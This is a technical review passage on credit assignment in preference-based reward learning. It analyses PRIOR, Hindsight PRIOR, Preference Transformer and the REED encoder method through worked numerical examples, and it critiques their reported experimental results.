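Their system can also detect that its vocabulary is too small. When an action fails, it looks for a concept that was missing then and present whenever the action succeeded. If no concept fits, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. PRIOR's losses provide no such warning. The program computes both priors and trains the reward model on them even if none of the predicates describes what the teacher cares about.

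*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI systems need a symbolic interface because people can't get by without symbols, whether or not the systems reason with symbols internally. A user study by Sreedharan and colleagues offers some evidence for this in explanations. People learning a Sokoban puzzle finished it in 44 seconds on average when the system explained failed moves through concepts, compared with 134 seconds when it highlighted regions of the image instead. But the teacher in PRIOR only compares two segments and never sees the symbols, so the symbols help only if they happen to match what the teacher noticed.

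### The reconstruction prior

The reconstruction prior assumes that the important steps in a segment are those that best predict how it ends. The program computes it as follows:

1. It converts the states of a segment into symbolic states.
2. A transformer with a single layer predicts the last symbolic state from the rest of the segment.
3. The attention weights in that prediction give each step a share of importance, and the shares add up to one.
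4. The reward model assigns a reward to each step from the full observation, and softmax turns these rewards into shares as well.
5. A penalty grows with the difference between the two lists of shares.

In symbols,

reconstruction loss = D(attention weights, softmax of rewards)

where D is a divergence, a number that is zero when two lists of shares are identical and positive when they differ. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the examples below use:

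D(p, q) = sum over the steps of p × ln(p / q)

It measures the average surprise of someone who expected the shares q when the true shares were p. A step with a large share in p and a small share in q adds the most to it.

Suppose a segment has four steps with attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. If the reward model gives every step the same reward, softmax yields 0.25 for each, and the divergence is 0.30. Raising the last reward by 1 lowers the divergence to 0.05. It reaches zero when the rewards are 0, 0, 0.69 and 1.79, or any four numbers with the same differences, such as −2, −2, −1.31 and −0.21.

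The prior therefore fixes the scale of the rewards as well as their order. An attention ratio of 6 to 1 always corresponds to a reward difference of 1.79. Labels from a teacher who never makes mistakes do not determine the scale, so the scale comes from a network that predicts states and has no information about the teacher.

PEBBLE (Lee et al.) also restricts its reward model, passing the output through a tanh function that keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Two rewards can then differ by at most 2, so their softmax shares can differ by a factor of at most 7.4. The reward model can't match attention weights that differ by a larger factor.

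### Important steps that are bad

Verma and Metcalf describe the prior in terms of the magnitude of the reward, so an important step could be either very good or very bad. But softmax gives larger shares to higher rewards, so a reward of −5 gets a smaller share than a reward of 0.

Suppose a robot falls into a pit at one step of a four-step segment, and the transformer gives this step an attention weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The fall is the most important event in the segment, and the teacher would give it the lowest reward. But the penalty is zero only if the reward for falling is 0.69 higher than the reward for each of the other steps.

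The same problem occurs on the grid. A walk from the interior to the left edge, which is closer to the goal, has a mirror image that ends at the right edge. The predicates do not distinguish the two edges, so nothing would lead a transformer that has seen both walks equally often to distribute its attention differently across them. But the true reward rises along one walk and falls along the other, so any uneven target that suits the first walk is wrong for the second. Only the teacher's answers can show along which walk the reward rises.

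In the later version without symbols, which the next section covers, Verma and Metcalf write that the attention map "does not form a reward target".

### The proxy-labelling prior

The proxy-labelling prior uses the teacher's answers. A second network, the proxy classifier, receives both segments of a pair in symbolic form and predicts which one the teacher preferred. Unlike the reward model, it doesn't have to score each step separately and add up the scores, so it can also respond to combinations of steps or to a contrast between the two segments.

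The program then measures how much each state influenced this prediction. It does so with input gradients, which show how strongly the output would change if one of the inputs changed slightly. A gradient is a bit like wiggling each knob on a mixing desk to find out which ones affect the sound. States in the preferred segment keep a positive influence, while the program makes the influences in the dispreferred segment negative. Softmax turns the signed numbers into shares, and the penalty has the same form as before:

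proxy loss = D(softmax of signed influences, softmax of rewards)

For example, suppose the four states of a segment have influences of 1.0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. If the teacher preferred the segment, the targets are 0.41 for the influential state and 0.20 for each of the others. If the teacher rejected it, the influences change sign and the targets become 0.14 and 0.29, respectively. The influential state then gets the lowest reward in the segment, as the pit example requires.

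This prior adds no information from the teacher, because the proxy classifier learns from the same labels as the reward model. Two segments of eight steps, with eight predicates per step, have 128 true-or-false inputs, not counting actions. With 40 labels, even a simple weighted sum of those inputs would have more weights than labels. Many classifiers then predict every label correctly but differ in which states they weight most, which is the same credit assignment problem the reward model has. The gradients depend on which of these classifiers training happens to find.

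Gradients can also vanish when the classifier is confident. If the program takes the gradient of the predicted probability, the influences are about 25 times smaller at a probability of 99% than at 50%. Unless the program rescales the influences, the targets in the example change from 0.41 and 0.20 to 0.26 and 0.25. The prior then pulls the rewards toward being equal for the pairs on which the classifier is most certain.

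### The combined objective

PRIOR trains the reward model on the usual loss plus both penalties:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + λ₁ × reconstruction loss + λ₂ × proxy loss

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each prior. The two priors can reinforce each other in preferred segments, but they can conflict in dispreferred ones, where the reconstruction prior raises the reward of important steps and the proxy prior lowers the reward of influential ones. Suppose both priors single out the same step of a rejected four-step segment. Attention sets a target of 0.36 for that step and 0.21 for each of the others, while the proxy classifier sets 0.14 for that step and 0.29 for each of the others. If the two penalties have equal strength, their sum is smallest when all four rewards are the same, so the priors cancel and only the cross-entropy loss distinguishes the steps.

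The symbols affect only the targets. The reward model takes the full observation as input, so it can still learn different rewards for cells in the same block from labels that compare two interior segments.

The priors still affect the rewards inside a block. All states of a segment that stays in the interior have the same empty symbolic state, so attention can depend only on the actions and on a step's position in the segment. The reward model doesn't take that position as input. If each cell appears equally often at every position, the uneven targets average out, and the penalty favours equal rewards.

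With PEBBLE's bound, this pull is weak. The grid's rewards span 14 units but must fit into a range of 2, so moving one cell closer to the goal adds at most 0.143 to the reward if the steps are even. For four interior cells in a row that approach the goal, the correct rewards diverge by only 0.013 from equal shares, while a label that the model can't yet predict has a loss of 0.69. At equal strength, the labels should therefore overcome the prior easily. At the rewards' original scale, the divergence would be 0.55, and the prior would be a serious obstacle to learning the distances.

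### The grid experiment

Verma and Metcalf tested PRIOR on an 8×8 grid with a synthetic teacher. With segments of eight steps, PRIOR needed 40 queries and PEBBLE needed 96. With segments of three or five steps, both methods failed.

The 56 queries saved are 58% of PEBBLE's total, slightly more than the half stated in the abstract. At three to five seconds per answer, they would have taken a person three to five minutes. The result is interesting mainly because a similar reduction on a task with thousands of labels would save hours, but an experiment on 64 cells can't show whether the reduction would be similar on such a task.

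Even for this grid, forty answers are few, leaving at least 23 of the 63 reward differences between cells to be determined by the priors or by how the network generalises. PEBBLE's 96 queries exceed the 63 differences, although some will have been redundant.

The failure with short segments is harder to explain, because credit assignment should be easier when a segment has only three steps. But 40 pairs of three-step segments contain only 240 visits to cells, fewer than four per cell, compared with 640 for eight-step segments. Lee and colleagues also found that a simulated four-legged robot learned better from longer segments than from single steps, and suggested that longer segments provide more context.

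For PRIOR, short segments have another disadvantage, which is that they often contain no change of symbols. If an agent moves at random on the grid, the share of segments that never leave the interior block falls with their length:

| Steps in segment | Segments entirely in the interior |
|---|---|
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 8 | 27% |

In these segments, the symbols don't indicate which step mattered. That can't fully explain the failure, though, because PEBBLE doesn't use symbols and also failed. Anyone applying the method to a new task first has to find a workable segment length, and each failed attempt uses up labels.

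Verma and Metcalf also ran PRIOR without symbols, computing the priors from the original states. The agent still reached the goal, but the learned reward was less similar to the true reward than it was with symbols.

One possible reason is the transformer's prediction problem. With exact cells, the previous cell and the action determine the last cell, so the transformer doesn't need earlier steps. Its attention then depends mostly on position and carries little information about the task. With symbols, the previous state doesn't show whether a move to the left will reach the edge, so the prediction also depends on when the agent last touched a wall and how it has moved since. Merging cells into symbols makes states harder to predict, which may be why the attention spreads over more meaningful steps. Comparing the attention weights of the two versions would test this explanation.

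### How close the learned reward was

When Verma and Metcalf forced the rewards to be negative, the correlation distance to the true reward was 0.54 for PRIOR and 0.82 for PEBBLE. By the usual formula, these distances correspond to correlations of 0.42 and −0.34.

PRIOR therefore did better, but its reward was still far from the true one, since a correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17% of the variation. PEBBLE's negative correlation is strange for a model trained on a teacher's correct answers, since it means the learned reward tended to rank behaviour in the wrong order. Requiring negative rewards shouldn't cause this by itself, because a network with outputs between −2 and 0 can represent the same differences as one with outputs between −1 and 1. The cause may lie more in how the restricted version was trained than in PEBBLE itself.

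How much these numbers mean also depends on what they correlate. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) found that Episode Return Correlation (ERC), a distance based on the returns of whole episodes, is less reliable than their own EPIC distance, which compares individual steps. In a task where an agent moves along a line, they compared two reward functions that always have the same best policy. The EPIC distance was below 0.001, while the ERC distance was 0.56 because the agent started from random positions. Two rewards that are equivalent for training could therefore have an ERC distance of 0.54.

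ERC also depends on the episodes used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues trained a reward model on synthetic preference comparisons in a small maze and measured its ERC distance to the true reward. The same model's distance was 0.025 on episodes with random actions and 0.36 on episodes from an expert.

A measure based on returns has a further problem if episodes differ in length. Suppose the true reward is −1 at every step and the learned reward is +1. The two rewards differ only by a constant, but a 10-step episode has a true return of −10 and a learned return of +10, and a 20-step episode has returns of −20 and +20. The correlation between the returns is −1, so the distance is 1, the worst possible value. Forcing all rewards to be negative makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise the distance may mostly measure whether the learned reward has the right sign.

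### Why the rewards come out negative

PRIOR's rewards on the grid were negative, like the true ones, although nothing forced them to be. The priors can't fully explain the sign. A constant added to every reward cancels out of the softmax shares, and so out of both penalties, and it also cancels out of the cross-entropy loss when the segments have equal length. The sign must therefore come from something outside the objective.

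This explanation is inferred from the form of the losses, and an experiment would have to confirm it. A new network typically starts with rewards near zero. Suppose training could adjust each step's reward separately. The gradients of a softmax penalty sum to zero over the segment, so training lowers some rewards by as much in total as it raises others. If the target gives one of eight steps a share of 0.25 and splits the rest evenly, training ends with a reward of 0.74 for that step and −0.11 for each of the other seven, so most of the rewards are negative although their average is still zero.

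PEBBLE's bound can also push the average reward down. If the important step has a target share of 0.5, its reward must be 1.95 higher than each of the others. That gap fits between −1 and 1 only if the important step is near the top and the other seven are near the bottom, which makes the average about −0.73. The penalty and the bound together therefore determine the sign of the average, although the penalty alone does not. If the target instead had one step that mattered less than all the others, the same mechanism would produce mostly positive rewards.

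PEBBLE's own loss instead raises the rewards in preferred segments and lowers them by the same total in rejected ones. The agent then learns to visit states with higher rewards, so most of the rewards it collects may be positive. If reaching the goal ends the episode, positive rewards give the agent a reason to avoid the goal, as in the earlier maze example.

PRIOR's advantage in queries may therefore come partly from the sign of its rewards rather than from better credit assignment. Two simple controls would separate these effects. One is to fix the episode length, so that the sign doesn't matter. The other is to remove the bound or start the network with positive rewards, and see whether PRIOR's rewards still turn negative. If they don't, a designer who knows that every step should be penalized would do better to subtract a constant from the learned reward, which requires no labels.

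### What has followed

The evidence for PRIOR comes from this grid. Verma and Metcalf mention a result on Montezuma's Revenge but don't report it in detail. No person answered the queries. Their later work still used attention to measure importance but dropped the symbols, so it doesn't test whether symbols help on larger tasks.

Three more recent methods use similar maps from states to predicates, but none of them learns a reward from preference comparisons. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), the task designer chooses the predicates by hand, and logical rules use them to recommend actions. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people advise the agent on which action to prefer in a given state. On the Atari games Kangaroo and Seaquest, the agent learned faster and reached higher returns when the advice came with symbolic abstractions.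 This is the closest of the three to a test of symbols with human guidance, but unlike a preference comparison, advice about actions directly specifies what the agent should do.

*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) defines an abstract state as PRIOR does, as the set of predicates that are true, but aims to discover the predicates instead of relying on a designer. It also notes that predicates usually stay the same from one step to the next, so a symbolic record of behaviour is much shorter than the original. PRIOR could use this by giving credit only to the steps where a predicate changes. For example, an eight-step walk from the interior to a wall and then along it to a corner contains only two such changes, so the credit from a teacher's answer would be divided between two steps instead of eight.

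## Priors taken from a world model's attention

PRIOR works only if someone supplies its predicates, and on many tasks nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Hindsight PRIOR (Verma and Metcalf, ICLR 2024) needs no predicates. Like PRIOR, it assumes that some steps of a segment deserve more credit than others. It finds these steps with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The world model learns from the agent's stored experience, which requires no labels.

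### From predictions to reward targets

The method adds the following steps to PEBBLE:

1. An encoder compresses each state into a latent state, a short list of numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct the original.
2. A transformer learns to predict the next latent state from the states and actions before it.
3. The program runs the transformer over a labelled segment and records how much attention each state and action gets when the transformer predicts what comes next. It adds the two weights at each step and averages the sums across layers, which gives each step a share of importance.
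4. The reward model assigns a reward to each step, and the program adds these up to get the segment's predicted total.
5. The program multiplies the total by each step's share to get a target for that step.
6. Training adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss, equal to λ times the mean squared difference between the rewards and their targets.

Suppose the reward model assigns 3, 2 and 1 to the three steps of a segment, and their attention shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The predicted total is 6, so the targets are 0.6, 1.2 and 4.2. The penalty lowers the first two rewards in proportion to their distances from the targets, 2.4 and 0.8, and raises the third in proportion to its distance, 3.2. These changes cancel out, so the total stays at 6 and the predicted preference doesn't change, provided that training holds the targets fixed during an update and can adjust each reward separately. The penalty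 therefore selects among reward functions that fit the labels equally well, which is what credit assignment requires.

Researchers call this return redistribution. It comes from RUDDER, a 2019 algorithm for tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. RUDDER trains an additional network to assign the late reward to intermediate actions (*RREDCoT*, 2026). *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) also keeps the total reward fixed, but moves it to events that help explain the outcome. If earlier events explain one of those events, part of the reward moves further back to them. The environment supplies the total in both methods, whereas Hindsight PRIOR uses the reward model's own prediction, so its targets change whenever the reward model does.

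Redistribution partly solves a problem with the symbolic version, which always gave important steps higher rewards. For example, if the robot falls into a pit at one step of a four-step segment, the fall might have an attention share of 0.4 and each other step 0.2. If the predicted total is −5, the fall gets the lowest target, −2, and the other steps get −1 each. But if the rest of the segment is good enough to bring the total to +5, the fall gets the highest target, +2. Attention shares are never negative, so all targets in a segment have the same sign as its total.

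The targets also depend on the constant offset, which comparisons of equal-length segments can't determine. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the first example gives 0, −1 and −2. The total becomes −3 and the targets become −0.3, −0.6 and −2.1, so the last step's target is the lowest instead of the highest. The squared errors sum to 16.64 for the original rewards and 0.26 for the shifted ones. The prior therefore strongly favours the shifted rewards, although both sets fit the labels equally well. The error falls because the rewards change sign, not because credit moves to the important step.

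The world model uses the same stored experience as the rest of the algorithm, so it requires no extra steps in the environment. Its encoder learns only during the 10,000 steps of exploration before the first labels. After that, the program freezes the encoder and updates the transformer every 2,000 steps. The penalty strength λ was 1,000 on the robot-arm tasks and 5 on the locomotion tasks. Verma and Metcalf explain that λ puts the two losses on the same scale, but the 200-fold difference suggests that λ would need to be tuned again for a new kind of task.

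### Results on nine tasks

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs per task. A synthetic teacher that made no mistakes compared segments of 50 steps. Label budgets ranged from 100 to 1,000 on the locomotion tasks and from 400 to 10,000 on the robot-arm tasks. At three to five seconds per answer, 10,000 labels would take a person 8 to 14 hours.

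The comparison included PEBBLE and three of its extensions. SURF adds labels that the reward model generates, RUNE steers exploration toward behaviour whose reward is uncertain, and MRN (Meta-Reward-Net) adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates agree with the labels. The scores below are averages over all of training, relative to an agent trained on the true reward.

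| Method | Robot arm, mean of six | Locomotion, mean of three | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Quadruped-walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight PRIOR | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| PEBBLE | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| SURF | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| RUNE | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| MRN | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The abstract claims gains of 20% on the robot-arm tasks and 15% on the locomotion tasks, which match a comparison with the average of the four baselines (0.55 and 0.51, respectively). The gains over the best baseline are 18% and 7%.

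The robot-arm result is more convincing than the locomotion result because Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on all six robot-arm tasks, by 0.02 to 0.10. On the locomotion tasks, its lead over SURF comes almost entirely from Cheetah-run. Verma and Metcalf write that their method matches or exceeds the baselines on every task, but in their own results SURF scores higher on Walker-walk and PEBBLE scores marginally higher on Quadruped-walk. The differences from SURF and MRN on the locomotion tasks are statistically significant at p = 0.035 and p = 0.044, but Verma and Metcalf ran eight such tests, and a standard correction for that many would require p-values below about 0.006.

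It is harder to say how many labels the method saves. On Door Open, it reached 100% success after about 350,000 environment steps, while the baselines needed about 550,000. Verma and Metcalf also report success rates of at least 80% with as little as half the feedback. But on each task, every method received the same number of labels on a schedule tied to environment steps, so an agent that learns faster from the same labels also appears to need fewer of them. Training each method with several numbers of labels would separate faster learning from a reduced need for labels.

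On Window Open, Verma and Metcalf also made 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels wrong. Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE in each case, and with 20% wrong labels it also outperformed PEBBLE trained on correct labels. The test is demanding because a label that is wrong 20% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits of information, and one that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.03. Hindsight PRIOR may have done better because its targets limit how far the reward model can distort individual rewards to fit a wrong label. However, it already had a large lead over PEBBLE on this task with correct labels.

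### Which part of the method helps

Verma and Metcalf tested whether the gains could come from any redistribution, since even equal shares might stop the reward model from assigning extreme rewards to arbitrary steps. They gave every step the same share, so rewards of 3, 2 and 1 have targets of 2, 2 and 2, and the penalty only reduces variation within the segment. This version was about as good as PEBBLE or slightly better, but not as good as Hindsight PRIOR, so the attention-based shares contribute something beyond smoothing.

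The exact size of the attention weights seems to matter less. Another version, which rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1 and then applies softmax, performed about as well as the original. This makes the largest share e (about 2.72) times the smallest, whatever the ratio was before. Verma and Metcalf describe this as amplifying the weights, but it can also flatten them. Shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would become 0.20, 0.24 and 0.55.

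The gains might also come from the world model's knowledge of the environment instead of from credit assignment. To test this, Verma and Metcalf replaced the attention penalty with a bisimulation objective. Bisimulation treats two states as similar if they have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. It is a graded form of model-irrelevance, the strictest of the five classes of abstraction. The objective trains the reward network's internal representation so that

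distance between two states = difference in reward + γ × distance between their next states

When γ is 0.99, two states whose predicted rewards differ by 0.2 and whose predicted next states are 0.5 apart should be 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.695 apart in the representation. The penalty is the squared deviation from this distance.

The bisimulation version did slightly better than PEBBLE and worse than Hindsight PRIOR, so knowledge of the dynamics probably accounts for only part of Hindsight PRIOR's gain. This comparison is weaker evidence than the uniform-share test, because another way of using the dynamics might have helped more.

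Hindsight PRIOR performed consistently when Verma and Metcalf increased the segment length from 50 to 200 steps. Adding SURF brought no real improvement.

Finally, Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the prior effectively replaced the labels, and the agent learned nothing. This is expected because the penalty is zero whenever the rewards are proportional to the attention shares. With shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the rewards could be 0.6, 1.2 and 4.2, the negatives of those numbers, or all zero. Only the labels can determine whether the important steps in a segment were good or bad.

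### Whether attention shows what a person weighed

Hindsight PRIOR uses attention as a stand-in for how important each step is to the person judging the segment. This rests on two assumptions, either of which could be wrong: that attention weights show which inputs the transformer relied on, and that the person would have relied on the same steps.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, question the first assumption for language models. They point out that attention isn't guaranteed to attribute credit fairly, that the last layer misses much of what happens in earlier layers, and that attention weights can't express negative credit. Averaging across layers, as Hindsight PRIOR does, addresses only the second point.

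The second assumption is more of a problem for preference learning. If a robot passes close behind a seated person without touching them, its next position is easy to predict without taking the person into account. A world model is therefore unlikely to give that moment special weight, even though the person might judge the whole segment by it.

As with exact cells on the grid, the current state and action in a simulated robot task usually determine most of what happens next, so attending to earlier steps may do little to improve the transformer's predictions.

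Verma and Metcalf reply with an example from Montezuma's Revenge, where some of the attention falls on the moment the character jumps from a platform toward a rope. They argue that such states summarise a segment, and that people judging behaviour also attend selectively to the states they need. They don't expect attention to match a person's reward function, which may depend on information the world model lacks. They cite the failure with a very large λ as evidence that the targets contain no information about the task. In their view, attention identifies events that may matter, and the preference labels determine the value of those events.

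This is a reasonable defence of the design, but the example covers only one jump. A game image may also not show which way the character is moving, so a transformer that sees one image at a time might need the launch just to tell the direction. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge as a limitation that the method assumes states important to the world model also matter to an arbitrary person. They add that different people may find different states important.

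The main experiments can't test this assumption because the synthetic teacher adds up the true rewards of all 50 steps with equal weight. The gains therefore suggest that the world model's attention was a useful guide to where the benchmark's hand-written rewards were large, possibly because those rewards depend on the same movements and contacts that make the next state hard to predict. They don't show that the model's attention matches human judgement. A later section covers evidence on what people attend to.

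### Learning the weights from the labels

If a world model's attention isn't a reliable guide, the weights could come from the teacher's answers instead. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the usual sum of rewards with a weighted sum:

score of a segment = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w_T × r_T

A single transformer produces both the rewards and the weights, and the difference between two segments' scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward at each step can depend on the segment up to that step, while each weight depends on the whole segment. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss with no added penalty.

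The researchers themselves acted as the teachers, giving 100 to 1,000 labels per task. The agents learned offline, from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. On four tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, agents trained with Preference Transformer scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a standard reward model and 59 for agents trained on the true reward. On four locomotion tasks, Preference Transformer scored 84 and the standard reward model scored 62, but most of that difference came from a single task. On the robot-arm tasks, their success rates were similar (75% and 73%).

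Kim and colleagues also found that the weights rose sharply at events such as a turn toward the goal or a fall onto the robot's back. This is more direct evidence than the Montezuma's Revenge example, since the weights came from human answers. Kim and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips with 300 human labels. A reward model that considered only the current state and action failed at the backflips, presumably because the state doesn't include the number of completed rotations.

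Learned weights have to come from the same labels as the rewards, and a small number of labels may not be enough to learn both. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Preference Transformer averaged 34% success on eight Meta-World tasks with 100 synthetic labels, while a standard reward model averaged 45%. Verma and Metcalf add that Preference Transformer ties the reward model to one architecture and that nobody had extended it to agents that learn online. Their method works with any reward model.

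### Taking the weights from a demonstration

Gao and colleagues get the weights from a single expert demonstration. For each step of a segment, their program searches the demonstration for the most similar state and action, and a softmax over the negative distances gives steps with closer matches higher weights. Like Preference Transformer, the method uses the weights in the segment's score. It averaged 62% success on the same eight tasks with 100 labels, a count that excludes the demonstration.

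The study is useful for judging Hindsight PRIOR because Gao and colleagues also put their weights into its redistribution penalty. This shows whether the penalty is a good way to use weights, whatever their source. On three tasks, the average success rates were:

| Labels | No weights | Redistribution penalty | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 35% | 49% |
| 200 | 32% | 36% | 61% |

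On average, the penalty made no difference with 100 labels and little with 200, while using the same weights in the score helped considerably. These averages are noisy, with standard deviations between runs of 6 to 29 percentage points on individual tasks, but the weighted score beat the penalty on all three tasks at both label counts.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict between the penalty and the cross-entropy loss. The penalty can also set conflicting targets for the same state. If a state has a share of 0.7 in one segment and 0.1 in another, and both segments have a total of 6, its targets are 4.2 and 0.6. But a reward model that takes only the current state and action as input must give it the same reward in both segments.

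The weighted score avoids this because the weights stay outside the reward model. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 1.4, and a label changes the last reward seven times as strongly as the first, whereas in the standard model it changes all three equally. However, labels have little effect on the rewards for steps with low weights, so those rewards depend largely on how the network generalises.

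Gao and colleagues used demonstration weights and offline data, so their result doesn't contradict Hindsight PRIOR's gains over PEBBLE. But it suggests that the world model's attention might help more as weights in the score than as targets for a penalty. Neither study tested using the world model's attention as weights.

Gao and colleagues also collected 200 human labels for each of two tasks. Their method reached 56% success on Box Close and 70% on Sweep Into, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. They suggest that a few key states determine human preferences, but they didn't measure which states the annotators considered.

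### Doubts about the sum itself

Other methods don't assume that a segment's quality is the sum of its rewards. A person may prefer a segment because it ends in a promising position, even if little happened along the way. *SP3O* (2026) therefore includes an estimate of future value in its preference model and doesn't train a reward model.

Reward learning can also overvalue actions that succeed by luck. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a gamble that leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time. When a teacher prefers a segment in which the gamble succeeded, the standard model gives the gamble as much credit as the good state that followed. The paper proposes learning rewards that depend on what happened next, then averaging them over the likely futures. Hindsight PRIOR doesn't average over futures,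 so if the world model gives a lucky gamble a large share of attention, the gamble's target reward is a large share of the segment's high total.

*PAWS* (2026) learns a score for each state and action from the labels, but updates the policy on whole segments, weighted by their summed scores. Errors in how the scores are spread within a segment then matter less, because the policy update doesn't divide the segment's total among its steps.

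### Redistribution in language models

Language models have a similar problem, since a reward model usually gives one score to a complete answer of hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words). *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) also averages attention across layers, but only the middle ones, and gives more credit to the tokens through which most information flows to the final answer. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward among sentences, then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a simpler method called RED, which applies linear regression to the reward model's internal activity to estimate each token's contribution.

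These methods redistribute the score of a reward model that has already learned from its labels. They can speed up policy training, but they don't serve the purpose of Hindsight PRIOR, which was to reduce the number of preference comparisons.

Cao and colleagues replace attention with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The Shapley value of a phrase is the average change in the score when that phrase is added, taken over all orders of adding the phrases. If a helpful sentence scores 3 alone, a rude one scores −1, and the two together score 2, their Shapley values are 3 and −1. Dividing the total of 2 in proportion to attention could not give the rude sentence a negative value. On three language tasks, agents trained with Shapley values learned faster and reached higher reward scores than those trained with attention-based credit.

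Shapley values wouldn't help with the reward models used for robots, however. Such a model scores a segment by summing the rewards for its steps, so adding a step always changes the total by that step's reward. Each step's Shapley value is therefore the reward the model has already assigned to it, even if that reward is wrong.

### Asking the teacher for reasons

A more direct approach is to ask the teacher what mattered. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets the teacher mark the steps that were most relevant to a preference. This sped up learning in experiments with a simulated teacher. Marking steps takes longer than choosing a segment, so a fair comparison would count the teacher's time as well as the number of answers.

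*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons from people instead of steps. People compared pairs of simulated off-road drives and ticked tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" to explain their preference. A network learned to predict both the preference and the tags from a shared internal representation. The tags identify which aspect of the drive mattered but not when.

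With 350 annotated pairs, adding the learned reward to the task's own reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tags, because the agent with the lower score had no human feedback. Nayak and colleagues also use a soft constraint that penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps. Smooth rewards suit a preference for keeping a safe distance throughout a drive. Hindsight PRIOR makes nearly the opposite assumption by allowing a single step to receive most of a segment's reward, which suits a task such as opening a door, where one moment may decide the outcome.

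## Abstractions learned from data

Hindsight PRIOR uses its world model only to set reward targets, so the reward model still has to learn from the labels which states are alike. An encoder like the one in that world model can learn part of this in advance, without labels. The encoder turns each state into a short list of numbers, called an encoding. If the reward model receives the encoding instead of the raw state, states with similar encodings get similar rewards.

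A learned encoding merges states by degrees instead of sorting them into fixed blocks. Suppose the reward is 2 times the first number in the encoding, plus other terms that are the same for two states. If their first numbers differ by 0.1, their rewards differ by 0.2, and only a larger weight could increase that difference. Nobody has to specify predicates, but the training objective determines which states end up close together.

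### REED: encoding what happens next

Metcalf and colleagues call their method REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics). They suspect that people judge outcomes rather than single states and actions, so a reward model should treat actions with similar outcomes alike. REED adds the following steps to PEBBLE:

1. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two into a joint encoding.
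2. A linear layer predicts the encoding of the next state from the joint encoding.
3. The state encoder also encodes the next state that actually followed, and training brings the prediction closer to it.
4. The program repeats this on all stored steps, whether or not they appear in a labelled segment.
5. A separate linear layer turns the joint encoding into a reward, and the program fits the reward model to the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss.

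The layer in step 2 is deliberately simple, so the joint encoding has to contain most of what the prediction needs. The program trains the encoder before it chooses each batch of questions. Because the encoder is part of the reward model, the labels can still change it in step 5.

The gain in data is large. On Walker-walk, the program requests 50 labels in batches of five, one batch every 20,000 steps. By the last batch, the agent has taken about 200,000 steps, and the labelled segments contain at most 5,000 of them.

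In the 8×8 grid, such an encoder could merge the 320 state-action pairs (64 cells with five actions each) into 64 outcomes. Moving right from cell (2, 4) and moving left from cell (4, 4) both lead to (3, 4), so an encoding of the outcome alone would give them the same reward. It would also merge pushing against a wall with standing still, which would be a mistake if the teacher dislikes collisions.

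### Two losses, and how an encoder collapses

Metcalf and colleagues tested two ways of comparing the predicted encoding with the actual one. The distillation loss is

loss = −cos(predicted encoding, actual encoding)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. During each update, the program holds the actual encoding fixed, so training moves the prediction toward it.

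An encoder can reach this loss's minimum of −1 by giving every state the same encoding, because the prediction is then always right. This failure, called representational collapse, puts all states into a single block, so the reward model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair of segments.

The contrastive loss measures how well the prediction identifies the true next state among a set of candidates. It divides each candidate's cosine with the prediction by a small number τ, applies softmax, and takes the negative logarithm of the true state's share. With τ = 0.005, the value in these experiments, a cosine that is higher by 0.01 gives a candidate a share 7.4 times as large. A collapsed encoder gives every candidate the same share, so with 128 candidates its loss would be ln 128, or 4.85, while an encoder that tells the candidates apart can get close to zero.

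The distillation version collapsed on both Meta-World tasks in the main results, Button Press and Sweep Into. In these tasks, most of the scene stays still while the arm moves, and the average cosine similarity between stored states was 0.9 before any encoding. The distillation version did not collapse with camera images, where the average was 0.7. The contrastive version did not collapse in either case.

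Training on the prediction task can harm the reward model even without collapse. On Sweep Into, Metcalf and colleagues trained the encoder only at every fifth update of the reward model, because more frequent training made the reward model overfit to the prediction task and predict the teacher's preferences less accurately.

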